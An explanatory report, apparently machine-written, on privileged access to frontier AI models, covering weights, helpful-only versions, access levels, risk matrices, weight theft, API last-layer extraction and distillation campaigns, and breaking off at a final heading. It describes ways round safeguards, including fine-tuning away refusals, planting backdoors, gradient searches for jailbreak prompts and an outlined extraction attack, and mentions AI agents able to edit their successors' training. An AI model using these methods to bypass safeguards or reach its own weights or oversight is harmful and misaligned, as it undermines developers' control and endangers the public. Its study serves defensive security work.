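# Privileged Access to Frontier AI Models: Weights, Unreleased Checkpoints and Versions Without Safeguards

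## What is privileged access to a frontier model?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. Most people use these models through a website or an app, or send requests from their own software through an API (application programming interface). The model runs on the developer's servers, and users receive only its output. Privileged access is any access beyond what these ordinary users have, whether the developer grants it, it comes with a job, or someone steals it.

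An ordinary user gets one finished version of the model. They can't choose an earlier or less restricted one, and they can't see or alter the numbers inside it. The developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, filters inputs and outputs, keeps logs, and can close the account. A business customer can also connect the model to its own systems, though not to the developer's. OpenAI, for example, offers companies administrator controls over how broadly they deploy Astra.

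This baseline applies to closed-weight models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as models that people can reach only through an API or similar means. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and outsiders can then inspect it and look for vulnerabilities in ways that a closed release rules out, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Privileged access to an open-weight model is therefore mostly limited to access before release and access to the training data.

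### What is inside a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, the design that determines how to combine them. The software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic with the weights. The intermediate results are called activations. The final step produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The software converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An ordinary user sees the chosen tokens and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

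Training adjusts the weights. The software compares the model's predictions with the desired output, computes a measure of error called the loss, and calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

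People use a model together with a good deal of other software. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reserve the word "system" for this combination of model, interface, filters and data connections. The system includes the system prompt, a text that precedes the user's words and sets the model's role. It also includes tool credentials, which are keys, tokens or accounts that let the model act on other computers, for example by sending email or changing code.

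### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic described its development in an April 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's training and tests. Anthropic first pre-trained the model on public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or to refuse anything.

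The model then went through post-training, which trained it further to be an assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution, Anthropic's document of intended values. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. So people who aren't employees probably work with versions that the public never sees.

During development, Anthropic kept snapshots (its word for checkpoints) and a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. It ran most of its published tests on the final snapshot, but used earlier ones to report on some behaviours and the helpful-only version for parts of its catastrophic-risk assessment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites one such use, a trial on virology protocols. Some participants had help from a helpful-only snapshot, while the comparison groups had either an older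 model (Claude Opus 4.6) or no AI.

For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, because early signs of strong capability raised fears that the model might damage the company's own infrastructure. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February. Outside groups, some of them government organisations, tested the model for risks including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic then released it to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only.

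Several versions of one model therefore existed within a few months, and different people had access to them. The people who train the model and those who run the storage would normally have access to the base model and raw snapshots. Testers and some trial participants used the helpful-only version, staff used an early internal version, and the partners got the final one.

Release doesn't remove these differences. Later in 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. For GPT-6 Astra, privileged access meant earlier access. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, selected organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got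 the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow within days.

### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards come in layers, and the location of each one matters a lot. Trained refusals are in the weights, but they can vary by user. OpenAI trained Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The system prompt is another layer. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on its claude.ai website in September 2026, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single exchanges and longer conversations.

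Another layer is classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic put real-time classifiers on Mythos Preview and set up access controls for exemptions from them. The outermost layer is the account, which the developer can monitor and ban.

Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The rest are software on the developer's side, so a copy run elsewhere lacks them. A "safeguard-disabled version" can therefore mean different things. It may be a model with its classifiers turned off, which still has its trained refusals, or a helpful-only model, which has no trained refusals but can still be run behind classifiers.

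### A narrow definition and a broad one

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses "privileged access" narrowly to mean an internal user group's "capability and permission to access an AI system" before external deployment. That period can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before release, and finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but made it publicly available only in early 2024.

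They expect three sorts of group to hold such access:

- The whole company, which may include contractors, depending on their contracts.
- Selected teams or projects, with members picked for expertise, security clearance or seniority. Fewer people can then misuse the model, but fewer can see what the team does with it.
- A few individuals, such as the board and senior executives, or in the extreme case the chief executive alone. Here Stix and colleagues see little or no meaningful oversight.

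They add AI systems as a further user group, and raise the possibility of a model that only other AI systems use.

Access may extend to the system prompt, and their example is an employee who instructs a model always to act in that employee's interest. They cite a milder real case, in which xAI's Grok 3 was temporarily instructed to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Many API customers write system prompts for their own products, but few people can write the one that applies to everyone else's conversations.

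Stix and colleagues say they had very little public information about what companies do internally, and their definition fits some cases poorly. Their examples of "selected teams" include government partners and outside testers, who aren't internal in the usual sense. They also acknowledge in a footnote that access can come through theft.

A developer may continue to use a model internally after releasing it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to definitions of internal deployment that cover only systems available exclusively to the developer, because a company may use a model for its most sensitive work while also selling it. They instead define internally deployed models by task, as models that do AI research, generate training data, run evaluations or maintain core infrastructure inside the lab, whether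 or not outsiders can use them too.

The same objection applies to privileged access, because the launch date changes little about it. An engineer who can copy a model's weights the day before launch can presumably still copy them the day after. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that employees or contractors might misuse, steal or maliciously modify internal models, but says that an internal model is likely no easier to steal than a public one.

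This report therefore uses the term in a broader sense, to mean any access beyond an ordinary user's, before or after release. This includes access by contractors, outside evaluators, vetted customers such as the Mythos 5 partners, governments and thieves. The US National Security Agency, for example, reportedly uses limited-release models to scan for exploitable vulnerabilities, according to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026). Because the category covers both a tester who can see some extra probabilities and a spy with a full set of weights, it needs to be divided into levels.

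### Levels and types of access

Access is usually graded by how far someone can see into the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access (send queries, observe outputs), grey-box access (limited access to internals) and white-box access (full access to internal states, with freedom to retrain). It combines each with information about the model and time to study it to define Access Levels 1 to 3 (AL1 to AL3). An evaluator gets minimal information and at least 20 business days at AL1, rising to comprehensive information and more time at AL3.

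Hurel and colleagues adopted these levels and combined them with types of access, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They considered only outside evaluators of closed models, but the types apply equally to employees and thieves. In the table, the row for the model as a whole follows Charnock and colleagues, and the other seven follow Hurel and colleagues. The examples are illustrative.

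| Access to | Black-box (AL1) | Grey-box (AL2) | White-box (AL3) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model as a whole | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; raw chain of thought; switching classifiers off | Logits and probabilities; some activations; fine-tuning on own data; classifier responses | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning with one's own loss function; full access to classifiers | A government tester questions a helpful-only version (black-box) |
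| Queries and inference | Final outputs; refusal patterns | Logits; raw chain of thought | Raw activations and outputs | A tester compares the probabilities of two answers (grey-box) |
| Model internals, reading | None | Selected activations; some architecture details | All weights, architecture and internal states | A researcher searches the activations for signs of deception (white-box) |
| Model internals, changing | None | Fine-tuning | Full write access | An engineer edits the weights directly (white-box) |
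| Configuration | Basic documentation | System prompts; environment parameters | Full configuration, including deployment settings | A product team rewrites a chatbot's system prompt (grey-box) |
| Training and evaluation data | Minimal documentation | Metadata; evaluation results | Full training data; threat models | An auditor reads the company's own test results (grey-box) |
| Environment and scaffolding (tools and connections around the model) | Model name; basic API access; input and output filters | Code execution; wider API access; authentication tokens | Full infrastructure access; network configurations | A coding agent holds a token for a company's code (grey-box) |
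| Computing infrastructure | None | Configuration of the servers that run the model | Full infrastructure access; hardware and network specifications | An administrator manages those servers (white-box) |

The shared labels do not always mean the same thing. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put both at AL2. For Hurel and colleagues, "white-box" access includes the weights themselves, but Charnock and colleagues allow for an arrangement in which an evaluator works on the internals through an API and the weights never leave the developer's servers. A contract that promises "AL2 access" or "white-box access" should specify whose definition it uses.

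Reading the levels as a scale of danger is a bigger mistake. Using a helpful-only version, or a model with its classifiers switched off, counts as black-box access because the user still sees only outputs. Yet Charnock and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that a malicious evaluator could get a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack, which would not require seeing the internals. Hurel and colleagues do rate each type of access for security risk, and they rate changing the internals as the most dangerous.

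### Reading, changing and running a model

Much of the confusion clears up once reading, changing and running come apart, since none of them implies the others.

Ordinary users can run a model but cannot inspect its weights or internal state. Someone who copies the weights without having enough computing power to use them can read them all but cannot yet run the model. An evaluator with API access to the activations can read part of the model's internal state without obtaining any weights.

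A customer can also change a model without seeing its weights. To fine-tune a model through an API, the customer uploads examples and the developer's servers adjust the weights. The customer sees only how the new version behaves. Charnock and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure service offers this for OpenAI's older GPT-4o, which makes it grey-box access that an ordinary customer can buy. Whether fine-tuning is privileged depends on whether the developer sells it to everyone, not on how deep the access is.

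Some people can even change a model without running it. A data contractor could slip poisoned examples into a training set without ever querying the finished model. Hurel and colleagues stress that such changes last. They affect everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas the effect of a jailbreak, an input that bypasses a model's safety training, ends with the session.

Tool credentials, unlike the kinds of access above, concern what the model itself can do to other systems. Stix and colleagues sort these permissions in a similar way, though they call their scheme imprecise: access to resources and information, the ability to write new code or tools, and the ability to execute, for instance by committing code without a human's approval. Such permissions are most worrying when a model has them over its own weights or oversight, or over its successor's. An AI agent that can read a lab's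 training code, edit it and launch a run is a privileged user of the next model, even if nobody has put it on a list of users. It is hard to tell from outside how close any company has come to this, but the direction is fairly clear. According to Axios, OpenAI said that Astra was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training.

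## Why assess access separately from capability?

Developers usually judge how dangerous a model is by testing what it can do, for instance whether it can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network. They learn little from these tests about who will use the model and under what conditions. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue that a system's risks and benefits depend heavily on who gets access to it and what kind of access they get.

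Suppose an ordinary customer and an engineer at the company that made a model both want its help with the same cyberattack. The customer has to get past the model's trained refusals and the classifiers, while the engineer may be able to use a helpful-only version, possibly with no classifier.

Publicly sold and internal models also differ in who might notice a problem. When a product is on sale, users report problems, researchers and journalists investigate it, and competitors analyze it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside a company produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Whether the company itself would notice a problem depends on its logging.

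A developer can limit how many queries a customer sends, trace misuse through the logs and close the account. It can close an engineer's account too, but that won't stop the engineer from using weights they have already copied to another machine. A customer can also change the model only as far as the developer's fine-tuning service allows, if there is one, while an engineer may be able to edit the training data, the weights or the system prompt and so affect what everyone else gets.

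However, the company knows who its engineers are, while its customers may be anonymous. Kwon and Casper give this as a reason why companies accept weaker safeguards internally. Privileged users therefore aren't necessarily more dangerous than ordinary ones, but a capability score can't show which group is more dangerous because it is the same for both.

### What release-based testing can miss

If risk depends on access, a safety test tied to public release comes too late for a model that is used before its release, and never happens for a model that is not released. Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before it was announced, and in April 2026 Anthropic had no plans to make it generally available. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that a model that is never released publicly does not get the outside testing and scrutiny that come with a launch.

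Kwon and Casper trace the problem to three assumptions that AI rules took from product regulation: that a company finishes developing a product before deploying it, that the danger comes from outside use, and that duties begin when the product enters the market. None of these fits a model that a company is still training and already using to write its own code. Released models tend to change at distinct points because customers want stable versions. Inside the company, staff can fine-tune a model continuously and connect it to other systems, so last month's test results may no longer apply to the current system.

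It's unclear how often testing falls short in this way. In 2025, Stix and colleagues suspected that companies find many faults in internal systems only after something has failed, but they called their picture of internal systems speculative. Some testing happens earlier, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. The gap is also narrower for a model that the company later releases unchanged.

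*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that a developer should report on an internal system, whether or not it will be released, if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has already made public. A more capable model would qualify, and so would one with fewer safeguards or one whose training makes misalignment (pursuit of goals its developer did not intend) harder to rule out. A helpful-only version of a public model therefore needs its own assessment, even if it is no more capable than the public version.

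### Two attempts to rate risk by access

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, made an early attempt to grade risk by access. It held working-group meetings, surveys and interviews over six months, and published the result as Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*. The scale has seven levels:

- Level 0: fully closed, with nothing available outside the developer
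- Level 1: a published paper about the model
- Level 2: queries through an API
- Level 3: an API that also reveals some components or training details
- Level 4: downloads for approved or registered users
- Level 5: downloads for anyone, with some components held back
- Level 6: everything open

Brammer rated each level against six risks. The rating for malicious use rises from low at Levels 0 and 1 to medium at Level 3 and high at Level 6, mainly because greater access reduces the money, computing power and expertise needed to adapt the model for harm. Other risks do not rise as consistently with access. The risk of reinforcing social bias is highest at Level 2, where a biased model can reach millions of people who cannot inspect it. Brammer found no study to rely on for the risk that AI systems act without human oversight, and used the working group's best estimate.

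The IST gradient is weakest on privileged access at Level 0. Brammer rated the risk of malicious use of a fully closed model as low because building, altering or reverse-engineering one takes great resources and skill. This is true for outsiders, but an employee who can already open the model needs none of that effort. The gradient therefore measures how far a developer has opened its model to the world and is of almost no use for assessing the people inside. Kembery and colleagues similarly said that research on access in general had concentrated on the public and neglected internal staff, governments and outside testers. They also warned that talk of a "spectrum of access" can wrongly suggest that risk rises in a straight line.

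RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix comes closer because it covers people whom a developer has deliberately let in. Hurel and colleagues based both the matrix and their types of access on a consultation of 39 experts, which included three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google supported the project. The matrix rates types of access against seven security risks and one outcome, weaponisation, which means using the model to do real-world harm. Their ratings follow, with a dash where they gave none.

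| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding a similar model | Tampering with the model | Safety bypass | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and inference | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
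| Model internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Environment and scaffolding | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

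A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main mechanism, and "low" means its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings measure how much the access contributes to an attack, not how likely anyone is to try it or how many people it would hurt, although Hurel and colleagues call them "severity levels". A high rating for the accidental exposure of test results clearly doesn't imply the same harm as a high rating for weaponisation through altered weights.

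Write access to the model's internals ranks as the riskiest type because it lets an attacker tamper with the model's behaviour directly. The attacker could poison the model, remove its safety training or insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Write access has four high ratings, and no other type has more than two. Queries rank among the least risky types overall, but they have a high rating for safety bypass because an attacker needs only a prompt to try a jailbreak.

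The matrix's ratings are expert judgement, not measured frequencies. Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative" and want data from real evaluations to refine them. They say that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Many of their examples don't involve evaluators. For tampering, they cite WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals made by fine-tuning GPT-J, a model anyone could download. One of their tables links authentication tokens and other tool access to stolen credentials, but the matrix has no rating for that combination. The matrix is useful as a checklist of what could go wrong with each kind of access, but a developer can't use it to determine whether its evaluators or its customers are the bigger problem.

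### A worked example

To compare the expected harm from two groups of users, a developer must estimate four things for each group: how many people have access, what share of them are malicious or compromised, what share of those succeed in causing harm, and how much harm each success causes on average. Multiplying the four gives the expected harm. Compromised users include honest people whose accounts someone else has taken over.

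Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a model has 100 million ordinary users and 2,000 people with privileged access, and each malicious or compromised person makes one attempt. Safeguards defeat 99% of the attempts by ordinary users but only 10% of those by people with privileged access.

| Group | People | Malicious or compromised | Attempts | Success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
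| Ordinary users | 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Privileged, low compromise rate | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 90% | 0.18 |
| Privileged, high compromise rate | 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 10 | 90% | 9 |

At the low compromise rate, ordinary users account for more than five times as many successes as privileged users, while at the high rate privileged users account for nine times as many as ordinary users. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases, and the ranking reverses at a compromise rate of about one in 1,800. Someone who knows the model's test scores and both success rates still needs the compromise rate to tell which group deserves more attention.

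Severity can also reverse which group poses more expected harm. At the low compromise rate, the two groups pose equal expected harm if a privileged user's success is only about 5.6 times as harmful as an ordinary user's. That is easy to imagine if the ordinary user gets one dangerous answer and the privileged user steals the weights, although the damage from a theft depends partly on how soon rivals would have matched the model anyway.

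For a harm that needs to happen only once, such as the release of a pathogen, the chance of at least one success is a better measure than the expected number of successes. If the attempts are independent, that chance is about 63% for the ordinary users, 16% for the privileged users at the low rate and over 99.9% for the privileged users at the high rate. The attempts may not be independent, though, because one phishing campaign or hacked server could compromise many privileged accounts together.

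Real values for the compromise rate are hard to find. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers tell regulators how many people have each tier of access and share records of security violations. It proposes putting most of this in a confidential annex, because details of a company's defences would help a malicious insider. That precaution is sensible, but the public would probably not see the number the comparison depends on.

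### Does access only multiply capability?

One objection is that access to a model poses no risk unless the model is capable. A thief who stole the weights of a 2019 language model could do little with them, and an employee can't extract virology knowledge from a model that has none. On this view, access only increases the risk from what the model can already do, and a developer that measures capability properly has measured the risk.

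The premise is correct, but a multiplier still needs to be measured, as the example shows, and developers can change access without changing the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* divides risk into means, motive and opportunity, and treats harm as requiring all three. Capability is part of means, while access is mostly part of opportunity, though access to a helpful-only version also adds to means.

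Assessing access separately from capability matters because the evidence for each goes out of date differently. The argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm weakens as models become more capable. The argument that access controls would prevent the harm can remain valid for a new model, but someone has to keep attacking the controls to find out whether they still work. A single combined score would hide which argument a developer was relying on.

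Multiplying capability by access also describes some attacks poorly. A customer who can only send prompts cannot put a backdoor in the weights that other customers use. A more capable model would change that only by helping the customer break into the developer's systems, which would give the customer privileged access.

Part of the objection still holds. Kembery and colleagues recommend that evaluators test a model under each style of access, measuring how well it performs harmful tasks, how well it resists jailbreaks and how much it improves with further modification. A developer that did this thoroughly would have separate capability profiles for ordinary users, people who can fine-tune the model and people who have its weights. It would still need to establish how many people have each kind of access, how well it has vetted them, whether anyone monitors them and whether it can cut them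 off. Much of that is ordinary security work. Privileged access should therefore be assessed separately, but it isn't a new kind of harm alongside theft, sabotage and misuse.

### Do thieves and safety evaluators belong together?

It can also seem perverse to put a spy who steals a model in the same category as a researcher who tests it for dangerous flaws. If "privileged access" comes to mean a threat, developers have an excuse to shut out the people best placed to find problems.

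Security practice already groups people by access before considering their intentions. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, the US government's definition of insider risk covers anyone who uses authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", which includes careless employees as well as disloyal ones. A thief without authorised access falls outside that definition but may well get in through someone who has it. If a hacker steals an evaluator's login, the hacker has exactly the same access to the model as the evaluator, however good the evaluator's intentions are.

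In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers whom it approved case by case. Within about a week of the first requests, the weights were online for anyone to download. Carefully checking applicants' motives would not have been enough, because Meta gave researchers copies that it couldn't take back.

Still, evaluators bring a benefit that thieves don't, and a sound assessment has to count it. Charnock and colleagues find that deeper access allows more confident evaluations while increasing the risk of leaks. An evaluator who can see activations and gradients may be able to work out some of the model's hidden parameters. Hurel and colleagues recommend protections suited to each type of access rather than a "blanket restriction". Kembery and colleagues add that excessive caution can delay safety research and concentrate decisions about AI in a few hands.

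To extend the invented example, suppose that 100 of the 2,000 privileged users are outside evaluators, and that their findings let the developer halve the success rate of ordinary attackers, from 1% to 0.5%. That prevents half an expected success. At the low compromise rate, the evaluators' own access adds only 0.009 expected successes, so giving them access is clearly worthwhile. At the high rate it adds 0.45, and the net benefit is marginal. If a privileged success is also ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, then at the high rate the evaluators' access does more harm than good, and the developer would have to vet them better or give them less access for their work to reduce expected harm overall.

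## What can someone do with a copy of the weights?

Someone who copies a model's weights and has computers to run them can use the model without the developer. The developer's classifiers, logs and account bans work only on its own servers, so it can't block or see what that person asks the copy to do. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights and judged that abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" is then quite feasible (RAND, 2024).

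The holder can also alter the model. Further training can often remove its refusals, and it can add skills, for example through training on a collection of software exploits. Nobody limits how often the holder queries the model or how much of its internal state they read. They can use gradients to search for prompts that defeat its refusals, then try those prompts on the developer's public version, which may well have the same weakness.

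Copying a file costs almost nothing, so a group that steals the weights can pass them to people who lack the skill to break into a lab themselves. It might sell the weights, publish them or give them to an ally.

### Why the developer can't recall a copy

A developer can't revoke a copy of the weights the way it can cancel a password. Its servers check a password at every login, but the weights run without contacting the developer and have no expiry date. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the same problem for models that developers release on purpose. After release, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model.

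While a thief keeps a stolen copy of the weights secret, police could still seize the server that holds it. But they would have to find the server first, and nobody could prove that there wasn't a second copy.

Meta permanently lost control of its LLaMA models in 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters (individual weights), which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. In early March, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. RAND calls the leak irreversible and says the leak of a model from the French company Mistral, which its chief executive confirmed in January 2024, is arguably a second case.

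No catastrophe followed the LLaMA leak, and in July 2023 Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. This is weak evidence about what would follow a leak today, because LLaMA could do far less than current frontier models.

### What the weights don't include

To run the model, the holder also needs its architecture. RAND considers this harder to protect than the weights, since it is small enough for an engineer to remember and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights. The holder then needs serving software, which loads the weights and handles requests. This software is free for open-weight models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends three such programs, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. For a closed model with an unusual design, the thief would have to adapt one of these free programs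 or steal the developer's own software.

Computing power is a bigger obstacle for most people. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters take up 1,050 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H200, an accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations), has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The weights fit, leaving 78 GB, about 7% of the total, for activations and for the intermediate results that the software stores for every token of every open conversation. The small remainder limits how many conversations the server can handle at once and how long they can be.

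Storing each parameter in half a byte would free another 525 GB, though this usually reduces quality somewhat. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would need 15 accelerators, which would take two servers.

Some open-weight models are smaller than this example, and others are larger. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters (Mistral, 2025). It uses only 41 billion of them for any one token, but the server still has to hold them all. According to LLM Stats, a website that catalogues models, the version stored at one byte per parameter fits on a single server of H200s. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 20 H200s at one byte per parameter, not counting working memory.

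Developers don't publish the sizes of closed frontier models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, and RAND could cite only an outside estimate that put the model's weights in the terabytes. It is therefore unclear whether a thief who took the weights of GPT-6 Astra would need one server or many to run it.

Running a stolen model, even on many servers, would cost little compared with training one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens for running such a model. At that price, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief's main constraint is scale, since someone with one server can't run thousands of agents at once as a developer can.

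Weights also come without tools, credentials or people who know how to use them. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI ran it on Kimi K3, which completed it in one of ten attempts. The testers had given the model initial access to the network, and the network had no active defenders. A real attacker has to find a way in, provide the software that lets the model issue commands, and notice when the model is stuck. Stolen weights are therefore most useful to a government or company that already has data centres and engineers, though a smaller group could rent the hardware.

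### Extracting part of a model through its interface

A customer can learn something about a model's weights without stealing any files. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models by querying the API.

The last layer is a matrix W with *l* rows and *h* columns. Here *l* is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, and *h* is its width, the length of the list of numbers that it works with internally. For a prompt *p*, the model computes a list of *h* numbers, g(*p*), and multiplies:

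logits = W · g(*p*)

The width is much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA models had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Each answer therefore contains 32,000 logits, but the answers can vary in only *h* independent directions. The attacker sends more than *h* random prompts, stacks the logits into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. About *h* of them are substantial and the rest are close to zero, so counting the substantial ones gives the width. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, its true width. The same calculation also yields W, though multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

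Commercial APIs returned logits for only the few most probable tokens, but they let customers add a bias to tokens of their choice. An attacker could therefore add enough bias to each token in turn to make the API return it, read its logit and subtract the bias.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's small ada and babbage models for under $20. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its full last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

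An attacker gets only a clue to the model's size and a small piece of its weights this way. The last layer of LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter version has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model, which is too little to run. Earlier methods that reconstruct whole networks work only on much smaller and simpler ones.

### Imitating a model through many queries

Distillation gets a customer much further. The customer sends a strong model (the teacher) many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model (the student) on them. Training raises the probability that the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answers. The student has different weights and often a different architecture, but it behaves like the teacher on the kinds of tasks in the prompts.

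Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute in 2026 is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

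Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with ordinary requests. Most of the prompts were about coding, tool use and reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which gave the student model examples of reasoning to learn from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

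US companies and agencies later made more accusations of distillation against Chinese companies. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank, describes a campaign of over 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. US agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory of 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September of distilling its models on a wide scale. China rejects such claims. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that foreign developers buy logs of other people's legitimate conversations, which banning accounts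 does not prevent.

These are mostly accusations by competitors. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses and account data and says it has high confidence in them, but SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student model improved. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says benchmark scores can't separate them from the effects of distillation.

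A distilled model may lack some of the most dangerous skills. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged 76%. The US models reached arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

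The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so any answers Moonshot collected from Claude would include few responses to such requests. This is plausible, but Kimi K3 may just be weaker on hard problems, and training on ordinary code can also teach a model much of the programming skill that exploits require.

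A thief with the weights wouldn't have this problem. CAISI and AISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off, which is close to how a stolen copy would run. The 76% is therefore a fair guide to what a thief could have had in July 2026. The 32% is a fair guide to what anyone could download once Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. The thief could also train another model on the stolen model's outputs, with no limit on queries and with the full probabilities for every token.

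### How long would a stolen copy stay ahead?

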